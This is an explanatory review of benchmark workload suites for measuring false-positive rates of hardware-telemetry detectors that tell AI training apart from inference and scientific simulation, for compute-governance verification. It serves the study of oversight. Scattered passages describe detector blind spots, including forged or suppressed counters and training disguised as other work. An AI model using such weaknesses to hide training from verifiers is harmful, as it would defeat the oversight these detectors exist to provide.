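# Benchmark workload suites for measuring the false-positive rates of AI training detectors

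## Training detectors and what their false-positive rate measures

A training detector is a classifier that uses measurements of computer hardware, called telemetry, to decide whether a chip or a cluster of chips is training an AI model. Telemetry includes power draw, memory use and data traffic, but not the contents of the program or its data. Interest in these detectors comes from AI governance. Several proposals would register, limit or forbid the training of very large models, and such rules are hard to enforce without a way to tell when training is happening.

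The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which people use for many things besides AI. A detector at a university computing centre would encounter climate models and molecular simulations, and would occasionally flag one by mistake. The standard measure of this mistake is the false-positive rate, the share of negative workloads (those the detector should not flag) that it flags. Measuring it requires choosing negative workloads and running them. A benchmark suite is a fixed, documented set of workloads, inputs and run settings for this purpose. The same detector can look very good or very bad depending on what the suite contains.

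### Who wants a detector, and what a false flag costs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early and detailed proposal in which firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural-network weights in the chip's memory, and inspectors would later check a sample of chips against the owner's records of its training runs. The same chips also run unrelated jobs, such as climate models, which need not log snapshots. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell these from training jobs, which should. The scheme therefore has to exempt some fraction of chips, and the inspectors' guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets them monitor. With a reliable training detector, fewer chips would need to be exempt.

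Cloud companies could also do the checking. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already record who rents which hardware and for how long, and that many also log power and network use. They sketch a procedure in which the customer declares what it intends to run, an automatic classifier checks the declaration, and the provider investigates further when the classifier's result is uncertain.

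*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for agreements between states, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. One layer uses sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. A verifier could compare the measured power draw with the pattern the declared workload should produce. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues to restrict or prohibit training above certain compute thresholds while allowing inference, the use of a finished model. This proposal requires a monitor that can distinguish training from inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists a 2024 report by Scher and Lisa Thiergart among the proposals that depend on the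 same ability.

The consequences of a false flag for a laboratory depend on the scheme. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given what can follow when a provider reports an innocent customer to a regulator. Baker and colleagues list ways to handle non-AI work in an AI data centre. If a detector flagged a university's ocean model, the group could move the model to ordinary processors, which may mean rewriting it. It could also give the verifier saved states of the simulation, so that the verifier can rerun the stretch between two of them and compare results, but somebody would have to store those states and supply a trusted machine. Or it could open its code and data, which is easy for a public ocean model and much harder for a drug company's screening project. Baker and colleagues also warn that if a verifier assumes efficient use of the chips,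 an honest operator with slow code will appear to have done computation it cannot account for.

### What the hardware does in training, inference and simulation

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) explains that this suits both deep learning and scientific computing. Matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models.

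Training repeats one cycle. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and the program measures how wrong the predictions are. The backward pass then computes the gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight in the model would change the error. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Chips that have worked on different examples must then combine their gradients, usually through a network operation called an all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the same total. Finally, the optimiser update changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step more than arithmetic does, and in their recordings it appears as a brief, deep dip in power.

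When many chips alternate between computing and synchronising in step, the power of the whole cluster rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a cycle of about one second, based on published measurements. Computation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power draw falls by about 30% while the chips synchronise. Over hours the load looks much steadier. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes thousands of chips running near rated power for days or months, occasionally dropping towards an idle floor of 20–25% within seconds and recovering just as quickly.

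Inference runs only forward passes, which in a language model fall into two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, in a short burst of dense arithmetic that draws a lot of power. Decode then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws less power. A busy server adds and drops users' requests at every decoding step, so its power draw fluctuates over a broad range of frequencies with no regular period.

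A scientific simulation also runs in a cycle. A climate code, for example, divides the atmosphere into grid cells and moves forward in small time steps. At each step it computes new values for every cell from the previous values in that cell and its neighbours. Many codes must also solve a large system of equations within each step, usually with an iterative solver, which starts from a guess, then repeatedly measures the error and improves the guess until the error is small enough. Since the grid is spread over many chips, each chip has to send the values along the edges of its section to the chips holding neighbouring sections. The solver often needs a sum over all chips too, which it gets from an all-reduce, the same operation that combines gradients in training. The code also pauses periodically to save its state to disk, as a training run does.

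From outside, a training run and a simulation can both look like heavy arithmetic, a wait for the network, and heavy arithmetic again. The time each simulation step takes depends on the grid, the solver and the machine, and it can be about one second. A facility power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues study picks up a periodic schedule regardless of which workload produces it.

Inference can also resemble training. Prefill-only servers under sustained load and bulk evaluations that run overnight repeat synchronous forward passes, which may give them a training-like rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training AI work on one type of GPU and compared their arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte moved to or from memory, with that of training. They found that 101 of the configurations (35%) fell within the training range. The chip's own electronics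 can also add a rhythm. On a single A100 GPU, Kimpson and colleagues found that the power-management loop caused an oscillation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied.

AI work mostly uses low-precision numbers of 16 or 8 bits, while much scientific computing uses 64. Heim and colleagues list counters that track operations by precision as one way to tell the two apart, but they add that cloud providers seldom collect that much detail about an individual customer.

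### What a detector can measure

The easiest data to collect comes from the counters already on the chip. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the job. One reading a second is too infrequent to trace a cycle that takes about a second, so this type of detector relies on averages, trends and slower patterns. The readings also pass through software, and Monfared and colleagues warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them.

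An external probe avoids that problem but requires physical access. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current-sensing coil around the power cables of one H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. This is fast enough to distinguish the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update within a single training step. However, the probe measures only one quantity, compared with the counters' nine, and this particular coil responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles per second, so it cannot measure the steady level of power.

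The coarsest option is a single power meter for a whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues found, on simulated power data, that such a meter needs to take at least two samples a second and average over no more than half a second. Because the meter records the total for everything behind it, synchronous training stands out more as the cluster gets larger. The power swings of *N* chips in lockstep grow as *N*, while the fluctuations of *N* independent chips partly cancel and grow only as √*N*. By the same reasoning, a simulation whose chips run in lockstep also stands out more in a larger cluster.

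Researchers have begun to connect these scales. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power measurements of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100 GPUs, taken every tenth of a second and fed into a model of an entire data centre. A simulation may look like training on a facility meter because of its rhythm but be easy to recognise from its memory use, and the reverse can also happen. Builders of a test suite therefore cannot assume that an error rate measured with one kind of telemetry applies to another.

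### The confusion matrix and the threshold

A detector usually gives one verdict per window, a short stretch of telemetry lasting seconds to minutes. Take an invented test set of 1,000 windows, 200 from training and 800 from other work. The confusion matrix sorts the verdicts by what was really running:

| | Detector flags the window | Detector passes the window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 190 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
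| Other work | 24 false positives (FP) | 776 true negatives (TN) |

Three ratios come out of it:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 190 / 200 = 95%. This is the share of training that the detector catches.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 24 / 800 = 3%. Some papers give specificity instead, which is one minus this, here 97%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 190 / 214 ≈ 89%. This is the share of flags that are right.

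Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96.6% here, but it is a poor guide because a detector that never flagged anything would still score 80%. Precision drops when training is rarer in real use than in the test set, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, because its denominator includes both training and other workloads that were flagged.

A detector normally gives each window a score and flags the window if the score exceeds a decision threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector in the example might catch 198 of the 200 training windows but flag 64 of the others, for a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 8%. The choice of threshold depends on who uses the detector. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false positives in return for higher recall, and a cloud provider to set a stricter threshold to avoid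 flagging legitimate customers. Raising the threshold makes it easy to get a low false-positive rate, so the rate means little without the recall at the same threshold.

One can also work backwards, fixing the false-positive rate first. Kimpson and colleagues define their threshold *v*<sub>α</sub> by

Pr(*V* > *v*<sub>α</sub> | *H*<sub>0</sub>) = α

where *V* is the detector's score, *H*<sub>0</sub> is the hypothesis that the facility runs only its declared workload, and α is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept, usually 1%. No formula gives the distribution of *V* under *H*<sub>0</sub>, so they simulated facilities running inference and took the value that 1% of the scores exceed. With 200 simulated traces, that allows two false alarms. The 1% holds for that simulated population by construction. Whether it holds for a real facility depends, as they acknowledge, on how closely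 the real workload resembles the simulated one.

### Why the suite is part of the measurement

The same dependence affects any false-positive rate, including one from real recordings. Suppose the 800 negative windows in the example consist of 600 of inference, with 6 flags (1%); 150 of rendering and idle time, with none; and 50 of a climate simulation, with 18 flags (36%). Those 24 flags give the 3% rate. With the same detector and threshold, the rate would fall to 6 / 750, or 0.8%, if the climate simulation were left out. It would rise to about 18% if climate windows made up half of the negatives and the rest kept their proportions.

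In general, the overall rate is a weighted average,

FPR = *w*<sub>1</sub>FPR<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>FPR<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>K</sub>FPR<sub>K</sub>

where FPR<sub>k</sub> is the rate within one group of similar workloads and *w*<sub>k</sub> is that group's share of the negative windows. Whoever assembles the suite chooses the weights, and gives a weight of zero to everything left out. They also choose the labels. A climate simulation is plainly a negative, but a small fine-tuning run is real training that a rule about very large models may not target, and a flag on it counts as an error only under such a rule.

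The effect can be far larger than in the invented example. Kimpson and colleagues tested classifiers with thresholds set to flag 1% of simulated inference traces as training. Those classifiers flagged at least 97% of traces from each of five other workloads that the researchers class as non-training, including a non-AI program with a cycle similar to that of training.

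## What current detectors have been tested on

Three studies from 2026 measure how well a training detector works on real GPUs, and a fourth tests measurements that a detector could use. Their negative workloads are mostly language-model inference, idle chips and single GPU routines. Scientific computing is a small part, and none of the four studies lists a complete simulation code as a workload.

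### Mostly inference

The largest and most varied corpus is that of Rahman and Tajdari, who made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, with up to eight GPUs working together. Of these runs, 537 were something other than training:

| Negative workload | Runs | Share of negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model inference | 264 | 49% |
| Image classification | 49 | 9% |
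| Other inference, such as speech recognition and image generation | 39 | 7% |
| Scientific computing | 65 | 12% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 | 7% |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 | 7% |
| Idle GPU | 34 | 6% |
| Miscellaneous | 14 | 3% |

The examples given of scientific computing are the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which breaks a signal into its frequencies, and n-body simulation, which calculates how a set of particles pull on one another. Many large scientific codes contain routines like these, but a production code combines dozens of them. The runs were also short. All 1,404 took about 65 hours in total, an average of under three minutes each. A run of that length would end before a simulation that saves its state every half hour made its first save.

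The 65 scientific runs represent about a dozen different programs at most, but the exact number is unclear. In one place the text gives 19 distinct workloads outside machine learning, while a table gives 16, and both counts include mining, rendering, video and idling. The overall total is also inconsistent, since the text gives 162 distinct workloads but the categories add up to 152 or 149.

For their main result, Rahman and Tajdari split the counter readings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features from each, such as average power and how regularly the power repeats. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. It reached 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false-positive rate.

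That 3.06% is one rate for all eight rows of the table. If every run supplied the same number of windows, the rate for scientific computing, which is 12% of the negative runs, could be zero if all the false flags fell on inference, or about 25% if they all fell on scientific computing.

Large simulations may be harder for the detector than the small programs in the corpus. In the version meant for deployment, one forest decides whether the work is machine learning before another checks for training. The first forest relies heavily on peak memory use, sustained utilisation and power draw. A simulation that fills the GPU's memory and keeps the GPU near full power for hours may resemble training on all three.

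Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real data centres run a wider variety of work than they tested, including inference servers with many simultaneous users, data-processing pipelines, and predictive analytics. Half of their negative runs are language-model inference, but the corpus lacks the busy shared server that a cloud provider would see most often. They also list the limit of eight GPUs in one machine, which rules out any simulation spread across a network. They do not list large simulation codes as a gap.

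### Single routines in place of applications

Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe on one H200 to make 420 recordings of work other than training. Of these, 170 are inference and 250 are what they call non-AI workloads. The 250 cover 25 labels, with ten five-second recordings of each, for a total of about 21 minutes. One label is the idle GPU. Each of the other 24 is a single kernel (a routine that runs on the GPU), repeated in a loop for the whole recording.

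The kernels include sorting, random-number generation, copying memory, building a histogram and several kinds of matrix multiplication. They also include softmax, layer normalisation and convolution, which are standard parts of neural networks and belong more to AI than to science. The kernels closest to a simulation are two Fourier transforms and sparse matrix–vector multiplication, which is the central operation in many iterative solvers.

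A loop of one kernel has no phases, but the most distinctive feature of training in these recordings is the brief drop in power during the optimiser update. A simulation also has pauses and changes of pace, for example when a solver finishes and the code moves on to the next time step. A detector could mistake these for optimiser updates, and tests on single-kernel loops can't reveal that error. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that the detector would pass a simulation.

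The inference recordings are a harder test. For each of 17 language models, Gargiulo and Kulp ran prefill-style forward passes at the same batch size as training, so that the training and inference recordings differ only in the task. They left out decoding.

Their random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955, a score that combines precision and recall and weights the three classes equally. Neither number is a false-positive rate, because both also count other errors, such as labelling a sorting routine or a training run as inference. The forest mislabelled about 32 of the 930 recordings. Depending on how many of those were other work labelled as training, its false-positive rate is between zero and about 7.5%.

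In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of GPU and the same kind of probe but made longer recordings, totaling 23.4 hours over 62 runs. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The non-AI class has ten runs, about 2.4 hours in total, of dense matrix multiplication, kernels limited by memory speed, and artificial periodic loads. The periodic loads have a rhythm that Gargiulo and Kulp's kernels lack, but the class still includes no real applications.

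Kimpson tested two detectors on this work, and they treat it in opposite ways. One is a classifier modelled on Gargiulo and Kulp's and fitted to labelled examples of training, inference and non-AI work. It raised no alarms during 0.95 hours of non-AI runs on the test day. The examples came from earlier runs by the same group, so the result shows that the classifier can recognise familiar kernels on another day.

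The other detector, which Kimpson calls a signature check, learns only from recordings of the operator's declared work, in this case decode, prefill and idling. It flags any window that looks different from all three. It was in alarm for 99.8% of the same 0.95 hours, which Kimpson counts as correct because the operator had not declared the matrix multiplications.

The signature check therefore has a different negative class, which is whatever work the operator declared. On the test day, it flagged 2 of 340 decode windows (0.6%) and 0.1% of windows from an idle GPU. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the check flagged every prefill window. It would presumably also flag a university's declared ocean model unless the verifier had recorded that model beforehand. Kimpson's declared work included no simulations, so the study gives no false-positive rate for them.

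### Corpora without a usable negative class

Some work that people cite in this area cannot supply a false-positive rate for scientific computing, however good its accuracy.

Monfared and colleagues time how long a GPU takes to answer a computing task, rather than reading the chip's counters. From a slow answer, they infer that something else is using the chip. They ran these tasks on a T4 and an H100, either with no other load or alongside a language model doing inference. The models ranged from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

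One test by Monfared and colleagues places 60 GB of random data in the GPU's memory and checks that it is still there. The largest model left too little room, so part of the data moved to the host computer's memory and the answer came late. A large simulation should cause the same delay, because the test detects only how full the memory is, but the experiments included no scientific program to check this. Monfared and colleagues write that they have not quantified false-positive or false-negative rates.

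A public dataset from a university cluster has the opposite gap, because every labelled job in it is a training run. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs on V100 GPUs and invited others to identify them from one-minute samples of utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. The jobs cover 26 neural-network architectures, and their best random forest identified the right one 93% of the time. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from these jobs, since its denominator, FP + TN, is zero. Tang and colleagues said they planned to add other scientific applications later.

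The labelled jobs in this challenge are all machine learning. They show that different kinds of training leave different traces, which is useful for building the positive class. They cannot show that classifiers can separate machine learning from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge as earlier evidence of this.

In older work on detecting supercomputer misuse, Zou, Li and colleagues (2019) separated illicit from authorised programs with over 95% accuracy on four generations of GPU machines (*Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines*). That accuracy does not carry over to training detectors, because the programs were labelled by whether they were authorised. Neural network training by an authorised user counts as legitimate under that labelling, but a training detector is supposed to flag it.

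### Recognising scientific programs from their power draw

Research on supercomputers has studied scientific codes much more extensively, though for other purposes. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to help administrators detect misuse of a machine, such as cryptocurrency mining. They attached one power sensor to a rack of 36 CPU-only servers and recorded 120 values a second.

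One study ran twelve benchmark programs 50 times each, giving each program the same input every time. Eight came from the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of small programs derived from fluid-dynamics codes. The other four came from a set that a US supercomputing centre wrote to imitate its users' applications when buying a new machine. The results exclude two programs that finished too quickly. For the other ten, the study tested whether a random forest could identify the program from its power trace.

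The results varied widely between programs. The forest identified three of the imitation applications perfectly. It found 97% of the samples from one fluid-dynamics solver, but only 3% of those from the conjugate-gradient program, a type of iterative solver that many simulations use. It found all the samples of an integer sort, but with a precision of 17%, because it also gave that label to windows from most of the other programs. If the integer sort had been the forbidden workload, this detector would have raised false alarms on most of the permitted ones, which an average over the ten programs would have hidden.

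Copos and Peisert also added the power draw of other programs to each trace to simulate a rack running several jobs. This lowered precision more than recall, so the extra errors were mainly false positives. In the 2026 test sets, each GPU mostly runs one job at a time, which makes detection easier.

A year later, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the idea on a single IBM server in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*. They ran six of the NAS programs, again on ordinary processors, and measured power at the wall socket. Their classifier reached a macro-F1 of 98% with one parallel version of the programs. In another experiment, they used a different parallel version and also varied how many processes ran at once, and the score fell to 85%. It improved when they gave each process count its own label. A program run in a new configuration can thus be a partly new workload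 for the detector, even when it does the same calculation.

Neither study includes any AI workloads. A training detector could confuse a conjugate-gradient solver with a fluid-dynamics solver without harm, because it only has to classify both as not training. The results show that scientific programs have recognisable power signatures, but not how similar those signatures are to those of training.

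The best evidence on that question comes from real jobs. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) analysed a year of power data from Summit, a GPU supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They averaged each job's power over ten-second steps, described its shape with 186 features and used an algorithm to sort similar shapes into 119 usable groups. They then used the scheduler's records to check which field of science the jobs in each group came from.

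Most aerodynamics jobs and most machine-learning jobs fell into the same broad category of compute-intensive, high-power work, so a detector that relied on the level of power would struggle to separate them. But the category contains groups whose power draw follows different patterns over time, and ten-second averages remove any cycle of about one second, so a faster meter might still tell the jobs apart. The records also do not separate training from inference.

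Most jobs in the Summit data, which come from a real workload, could not be sorted into usable groups. Karimi and colleagues started with about 200,000 jobs and kept about 60,000. The rest did not fit any group, or landed in groups too small or too mixed to use. A test suite of a few well-behaved programs resembles the jobs they kept more than the jobs they discarded.

### New runs, new programs and new days

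A false-positive rate also depends on how the researchers split their data between fitting and testing the detector. If windows from one run are in both sets, the detector can succeed by recognising that run. Rahman and Tajdari prevented this with five-fold cross-validation grouped by run. They divided the runs into five parts, fitted the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

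When researchers split the data by run, the detector can still train on one run of an FFT and be tested on another run of the same FFT. The resulting false-positive rate is therefore for programs the detector has already seen. A regulator would also encounter programs that nobody had thought to include in the data. The closest test of that is an application-level holdout, in which researchers train the detector without any runs of the application they test it on.

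Rahman and Tajdari did something close to this. When they held out one workload at a time, the average accuracy on the missing workload was 97.6%. On new runs of workloads it already knew, they report 100%. (The pooled 98.2% may be lower than that because the pooled test also includes training disguised as other work.)

The average accuracy, which dropped from 100% to 97.6%, covers about 90 workloads, most of them training or inference. If each counts equally, the detector could score roughly 97.6% by always misclassifying two workloads and always classifying the other 88 correctly. Both of those two could be scientific programs. The average doesn't show whether they are, and it also combines missed training with false alarms.

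Gargiulo and Kulp grouped their folds by language model, so every training or inference trace in the test came from a model that was absent from the fitting data. That is a strict test for the AI classes, but it has no obvious equivalent for a sorting routine, which has no model. If the ten recordings of a kernel were split between the fitting data and the test, the detector was tested on a kernel it had already been fitted to.

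Kimpson split the recordings by day, training the detectors on earlier recordings, choosing the thresholds on a separate day, and testing on a later day. Results varied between days even for an idle GPU. The signature check flagged 9% of idle windows on the threshold day but only 0.1% on the day before. In a separate trial that used about four minutes of one decode run as the only reference, the check flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on these recordings, and one labelled all the prefill as training.

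Over longer periods, the workload changes. Karimi and colleagues fitted a classifier to nine months of jobs on Summit, then used it to assign later jobs to the same 96 groups. Its accuracy was 87% over the following week and 49% over the following three months. Choosing among 96 groups is much harder than deciding whether a job is training, so a training detector may not lose accuracy as fast. But a false-positive rate measured once, on a fixed set of programs, may go out of date.

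A detector's accuracy can depend on which part of a run it is tested on. Kimpson's signature check flagged five of 850 decode windows across five runs, and each was the first window of its run. Tang and colleagues got their best accuracy, 93%, from the middle minute of each job, while the same type of classifier reached no more than 83% on the first minute. They suggest this is because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every model. Recordings in which a kernel loops from start to finish don't include such stages.

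### Coverage by workload family

None of the studies that measured real hardware has both a labelled training class and more than a few scientific programs. Only the Summit data include production simulations. "None named" in the table means the published description mentions no such workload.

| Study | Labelled training | AI inference | Kernels and artificial loads | Scientific benchmarks or small programs | Production simulations | Mining, rendering, video | Idle |
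| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Yes | 352 runs | FFT | n-body and others | None named | 72 runs | 34 runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Yes | Prefill only, 170 recordings | 24 kernels | None | None | None | 10 recordings |
| Kimpson | Yes | Decode and prefill of one model | 10 runs | None | None | None | 6 runs |
| Monfared and colleagues | No | Several language models | None | None | None | None | Yes |
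| Tang and colleagues | Yes, all 3,430 jobs | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Copos and Peisert | No | None | None | 12 programs, 10 with results | None | None | None |
| Köhler and colleagues | No | None | None | 6 programs | None | None | None |
| Karimi and colleagues | No | Not labelled | None named | None named | Yes, labelled only by field of science | None named | None named |

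## Scientific machine-learning benchmarks and which flags count as errors

MLPerf HPC (high-performance computing) is a set of supercomputer benchmarks with tasks from cosmology, climate science, chemistry and biology. Every task trains a neural network. The two original tasks, CosmoFlow and DeepCAM, use the same forward passes, backward passes and optimiser updates as a language model in training. A detector that flags DeepCAM has therefore correctly identified what the chips are doing, though a climate group that has to explain itself to an inspector may still see the flag as a mistake.

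### Technical and policy false positives

A technical false positive is a flag on work that is not training, such as an ocean model with no machine learning in it. A policy false positive is a flag on real training that the rule in question does not target.

Whether a flag on DeepCAM is a policy false positive therefore depends on the rule. Rahman and Tajdari give the example of US Executive Order 14110, which from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. DeepCAM is far below that threshold, so a flag on it would be an error under the order but correct under a rule that banned all training on a particular cluster.

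The choice of label can change the reported rate a great deal, as in this invented test set:

| Workload | Windows | Flagged | Technical label | Label under a rule on very large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate simulation | 400 | 12 | Negative | Negative |
| Language-model inference | 400 | 8 | Negative | Negative |
| DeepCAM training | 200 | 190 | Positive | Negative |
| Training of a very large language model | 200 | 196 | Positive | Positive |
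| False-positive rate | | | 20 / 800 = 2.5% | 210 / 1,000 = 21% |
| Precision | | | 386 / 406 = 95% | 196 / 406 = 48% |

The rate under the rule counts both kinds of error, and nearly all of the 21% comes from DeepCAM. This rate can also rise when the detector improves. If the detector flagged all 200 DeepCAM windows, its technical recall would rise from 96.5% to 99%, but its false-positive rate under the rule would rise from 21% to 22%.

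Rahman and Tajdari want to determine whether a monitored GPU is being used for training, whatever the training is for, so they use the technical label. Their 3.06% is therefore a technical rate. The ordinary training runs they name are of image and language models, and Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings all come from language models. Neither study shows how often its detector would flag a scientific model in training.

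### CosmoFlow and DeepCAM

*MLPerf HPC* (Farrell, Emani and colleagues, 2021) describes the suite and its first round of results, from 2020. The suite belongs to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Participants train a given model until it reaches a fixed accuracy, called the quality target, and their score is the time this takes. In the closed division everyone must use an equivalent model and training algorithm, while the open division allows changes to both. The closed division suits a detector test better because its rules specify the workload.

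CosmoFlow estimates four numbers that describe the universe, such as how much matter it contains, from the way dark matter is spread through space. Its data are simulations cut into cubes of 128 × 128 × 128 cells, with four channels for different distances. The model is a three-dimensional convolutional network, which passes small filters over the data to pick out local patterns. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The training set has about 262,000 cubes, and the whole dataset is 5.1 TB. The quality target is a mean absolute error below 0.124. Some runs need many more passes through the data than others to reach it, so the rules require ten runs.

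DeepCAM detects extreme weather in climate simulation output. Each input is an image of 1,152 × 768 pixels with 16 channels, and the network labels every pixel as tropical cyclone, atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) or background. The 8.8 TB dataset includes about 121,000 training images. The target is 0.82 for intersection over union, the area where the predicted and reference regions overlap divided by the area they cover together.

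Most participants gave each chip a complete copy of the model and one or two samples at a time, then combined the gradients with an all-reduce. The team on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer without GPUs, also divided single CosmoFlow cubes among as many as 16 processors. Applying a filter at the edge of one piece requires values from the next, so neighbouring processors had to exchange their edges, as they do in a climate simulation. A network traffic monitor would therefore detect a pattern typical of simulation, even though the run is training. On GPU machines, Farrell and colleagues found that communication between chips took 10–40% of the run time, depending on scale.

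The first-round GPU submissions used between 64 and 2,048 GPUs. CosmoFlow took about six hours on 64 V100s and 13 minutes on 2,048. The runs whose compute use Farrell and colleagues compare in detail took 149 to 451 GPU-hours each. A test suite could repeat runs of this size many times, though they require considerable storage.

Storage speed can also affect a detector's results. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Applications on Heterogeneous Architecture using Reframe*, Rae, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran CosmoFlow and DeepCAM on four A100 GPUs at the University of Edinburgh. Computation took up only 49% of the time for CosmoFlow and 13.5% for DeepCAM, compared with 79% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The rest of the time for CosmoFlow and DeepCAM went on copying data to the GPUs, which Rae and colleagues attribute partly to a slow file system. Official MLPerf runs mostly avoid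 this problem by first copying the data to storage or memory close to the chips. A detector that looks for sustained utilisation might therefore flag DeepCAM on a machine with fast storage but not on a slower one, so a suite has to specify the storage along with the model.

### Windows without training inside a training run

Even a correctly labelled training run includes periods without training. Farrell and colleagues used the benchmark's logs to split each run into staging (copying the data into place), training and evaluation. Staging took from under 1% to 20% of the total time. Evaluation is inference, because the program runs the model on test data without changing its weights. It took 36% of DeepCAM's time on one 64-GPU system, whose operators tested the model often, and 4% or less on another.

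If a suite gives every window the label of its whole run, a detector that does not flag an evaluation window is counted as missing a detection, even though no training was under way. On the 64-GPU system, this could affect more than a third of the windows. The suite's builders can avoid the problem by using the timestamps in the logs to label each window by phase. A rule may still need a label for the whole run, which a detector can get right by combining its verdicts over many windows.

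Start-up can take up a sizeable share of a short benchmark run. *ScaleFold* (2024) reports an eight-minute run of a later task in the suite on 2,080 H100 GPUs, with initialisation and compilation taking about two of those minutes.

### The later tasks and the end of the suite

That later task is OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is based on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2. MLCommons had already added Open Catalyst in 2021 (insideHPC, *MLPerf Releases Results for HPC v1.0 ML Training Benchmark*, 2021). Open Catalyst trains a model to predict the forces among atoms in molecules, and one submission used 512 A100s on the Perlmutter supercomputer. MLCommons lists DimeNet++, a network that works on graphs of atoms, as the reference model, with a target error of 0.036.

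The 2021 round also introduced a throughput score for training many models at once, and Nvidia ran 256 DeepCAM jobs simultaneously. Jobs like these don't have to run in sync, so a facility's power meter could show a steadier load from many of them than from one large run.

Version 3.0 of MLPerf HPC added OpenFold. *MLPerf HPC*, a page by NERSC, the US computing centre that runs Perlmutter, reports 30 results for that version, dated 8 November 2023. By then, the best DeepCAM result was 14 times faster than in the first round. A benchmark's name therefore isn't enough to identify a workload in a detector test, because telemetry from 2020 and 2023 runs could look quite different.

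No round has taken place since. MLCommons' *October 21, 2024 HPC Working Group Meeting* (2024) reports that the organisers cancelled version 4.0 for lack of submissions and planned to close the group and hand its benchmarks to the consortium's science group. The two groups had merged by February 2025, when MLCommons (2025) listed the public repositories holding the code and results of all four rounds. In its minutes from that April, MLCommons (2025) confirms that the benchmarks are still available and that the science group wants a categorised set of benchmarks, with no new round of submissions.

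People still run the old tasks, but nobody is updating the models or collecting new reference results. *Multi-Resolution Model Fusion for Accelerating the Convolutional Neural Network Training* (2025) uses CosmoFlow as a test problem, and NHR-Verein's *Mini Tutorial Using MLPerf at JSC* covers all four tasks on a machine with H100-generation GPUs at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany.

The nearest thing to a successor is the catalogue in *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025), which sorts scientific machine-learning benchmarks by field and type of task and scores each out of 5 on criteria such as software, data and documentation. The MLPerf HPC tasks average 4.17, just below the 4.5 needed for endorsement. Hawks and colleagues expect users to choose from the catalogue, but many entries are unsuitable as training workloads. Some are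 exam questions for language models, and others are tiny classifiers that must produce a result within a microsecond on specialized chips.

Hawks and colleagues also suggest a way to choose workloads. They recorded the power draw of a range of GPU programs, including ordinary scientific codes, machine learning and mixtures of the two, and built a tree that grouped the programs by how similar their power distributions were. Cutting the tree at one level gave low-power, high-power and mixed groups. A suite builder could use this method to avoid including several scientific models with similar power distributions. The distributions leave out the order of the readings, though, so the power draw of two programs in the same group may change over time in quite different ways.

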